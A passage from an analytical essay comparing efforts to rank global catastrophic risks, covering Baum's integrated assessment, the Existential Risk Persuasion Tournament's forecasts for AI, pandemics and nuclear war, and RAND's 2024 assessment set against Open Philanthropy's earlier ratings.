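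These steps correspond closely to importance, tractability and crowdedness. The main difference is that Baum wanted to measure how much each action would reduce the total risk, including its effects on several dangers at once. His example was a choice between research on safe AI and a carbon tax. He declined to guess which was better because it would be "rather poor form to prejudge the results".

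He expected the work to take a long time because his group was small. The group had made the most progress on nuclear war, with a study of the probability of one kind of nuclear war and some ideas for surviving a nuclear winter. *Towards an integrated assessment of global catastrophic risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2017) still presented only the concept and some initial work. A funder that decided in 2015 to wait for the answer would have made no grants in the meantime.

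Baum also doubted there would be a single answer, because people have different skills and opportunities. For example, someone who understands computers might do more good on AI, while someone who understands energy might do more on climate change. Open Philanthropy made a similar allowance in its 2016 case for AI, which it called an outstanding opportunity "for someone in our position". A ranking made for one funder may therefore be useful even if no ranking fits everyone.

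### What did the forecasters add?

Researchers have tried many ways to quantify these risks, from opinion polls to simple models, and *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* describes benefits and limits of each. The largest attempt to forecast them was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups among the 169 participants: experts on particular risks, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods.

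They estimated the chance of human extinction and the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a span of five years, roughly the scale of a Level 1 event. The table gives the median forecasts for the period up to 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
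| Engineered pandemic | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The experts and the superforecasters both thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which agrees with Open Philanthropy's choice in 2016. For lesser catastrophes, the experts put AI first and the superforecasters put nuclear war first, and neither group put engineered pandemics above nuclear war. This gives some support to the view that nuclear war deserved a higher rank. But natural pandemics add to the case for biosecurity, and the forecasts don't account for how crowded each field was.

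The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic was a hundred times the superforecasters', and their estimate for AI was about eight times as high. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to become experts on it, which may explain part of the gap. The participants had months to persuade one another and few changed their minds, so a lack of discussion doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

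Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all short-term ones whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in clean technology. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

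The results on the four questions about AI are only weak evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about the danger from AI. All four questions depended on the same surprise, the rapid improvement of large models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. They also measured what AI could do, and a capable system is not necessarily deadly. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

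Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens will not settle the matter soon either. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The experts' 12% then implies about 0.16% a year, and the superforecasters' 2.13% implies about 0.03%. Four years without a catastrophe should shift the odds towards the superforecasters' forecast by only about half of one per cent. Exact percentages for such rare events are therefore almost as hard to test as Open Philanthropy's verbal ratings, which were impossible to score.

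The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, though individuals could not beat a simple rule that current trends would continue. This suggests that Open Philanthropy's staff, who spoke to dozens of experts, could have improved their method with little extra work by asking each expert for a numerical estimate. The median would still have contained any mistakes the experts shared, but the spread would have shown readers how much the experts disagreed.

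### What did the US government's assessment find?

In 2022, Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks, which the research organisation RAND carried out. The law used two categories much like Beckstead's. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), it defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as a risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. RAND's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), had 19 authors and covered six dangers, all of which Open Philanthropy had examined a decade earlier.

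| Risk | Open Philanthropy, 2013–2015 | Willis and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | About 1 in 100,000 per century for undiscovered ones at least 1 km across | One impact by an object of about 3 km every 10 million years |
| Volcanoes | Major crop failures no more than once in 10,000 years | A grade 8 eruption about once in 15,000 years |
| Climate change | About a 10% chance of more than 6.4°C of warming by 2100 | Less than a 1% chance of more than 4°C |
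| Nuclear war | "Unlikely" | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% |
| Pandemics | Natural: more than 50% likely in 100 years. Synthetic: "quite plausible" | Strong evidence that natural ones will increase, little evidence about engineered ones |
| AI | "Plausible" | "Deeply uncertain" |

The brief investigations of natural hazards hold up well. Like Berger before it, RAND found no credible way to prevent a very large eruption. Climate change is the clearest case in which estimates have changed, and extreme warming now looks much less likely than Open Philanthropy's staff believed. That weakens their argument for geoengineering as an emergency measure, but not the case for rules about its use.

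The official study had more people than Open Philanthropy, public money and another decade of research to draw on, but it settled very little about the human-made dangers that Open Philanthropy cared about most. It found hardly any empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe, and little rigorous modelling, so it had to describe the risk in words. One section is headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". The study concluded that the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change seemed likely to grow over the next decade, but that the uncertainty about AI was too large to say how much that risk would change.

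The study improved on the 2015 sheets by reporting the quality of the evidence for each risk separately from the risk itself. The sheets rated both AI and biosecurity "High", but readers had to search the details to see how much the evidence for them differed. An extra column for the quality of the evidence would have made the difference obvious.

None of this later work shows whether grants made decades before a danger arrives reduce it. Baum planned to estimate how much each action would help, but the project was still at an early stage when last described in 2017. The tournament's forecasts of risk do not show what a donor could change. Willis and colleagues listed ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely, including a pause in development until safety protocols exist, but they suggested no plans for recovery because they thought it too unclear how such a catastrophe would unfold. They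 recommended both more research and planning that allows for uncertainties research will not remove.
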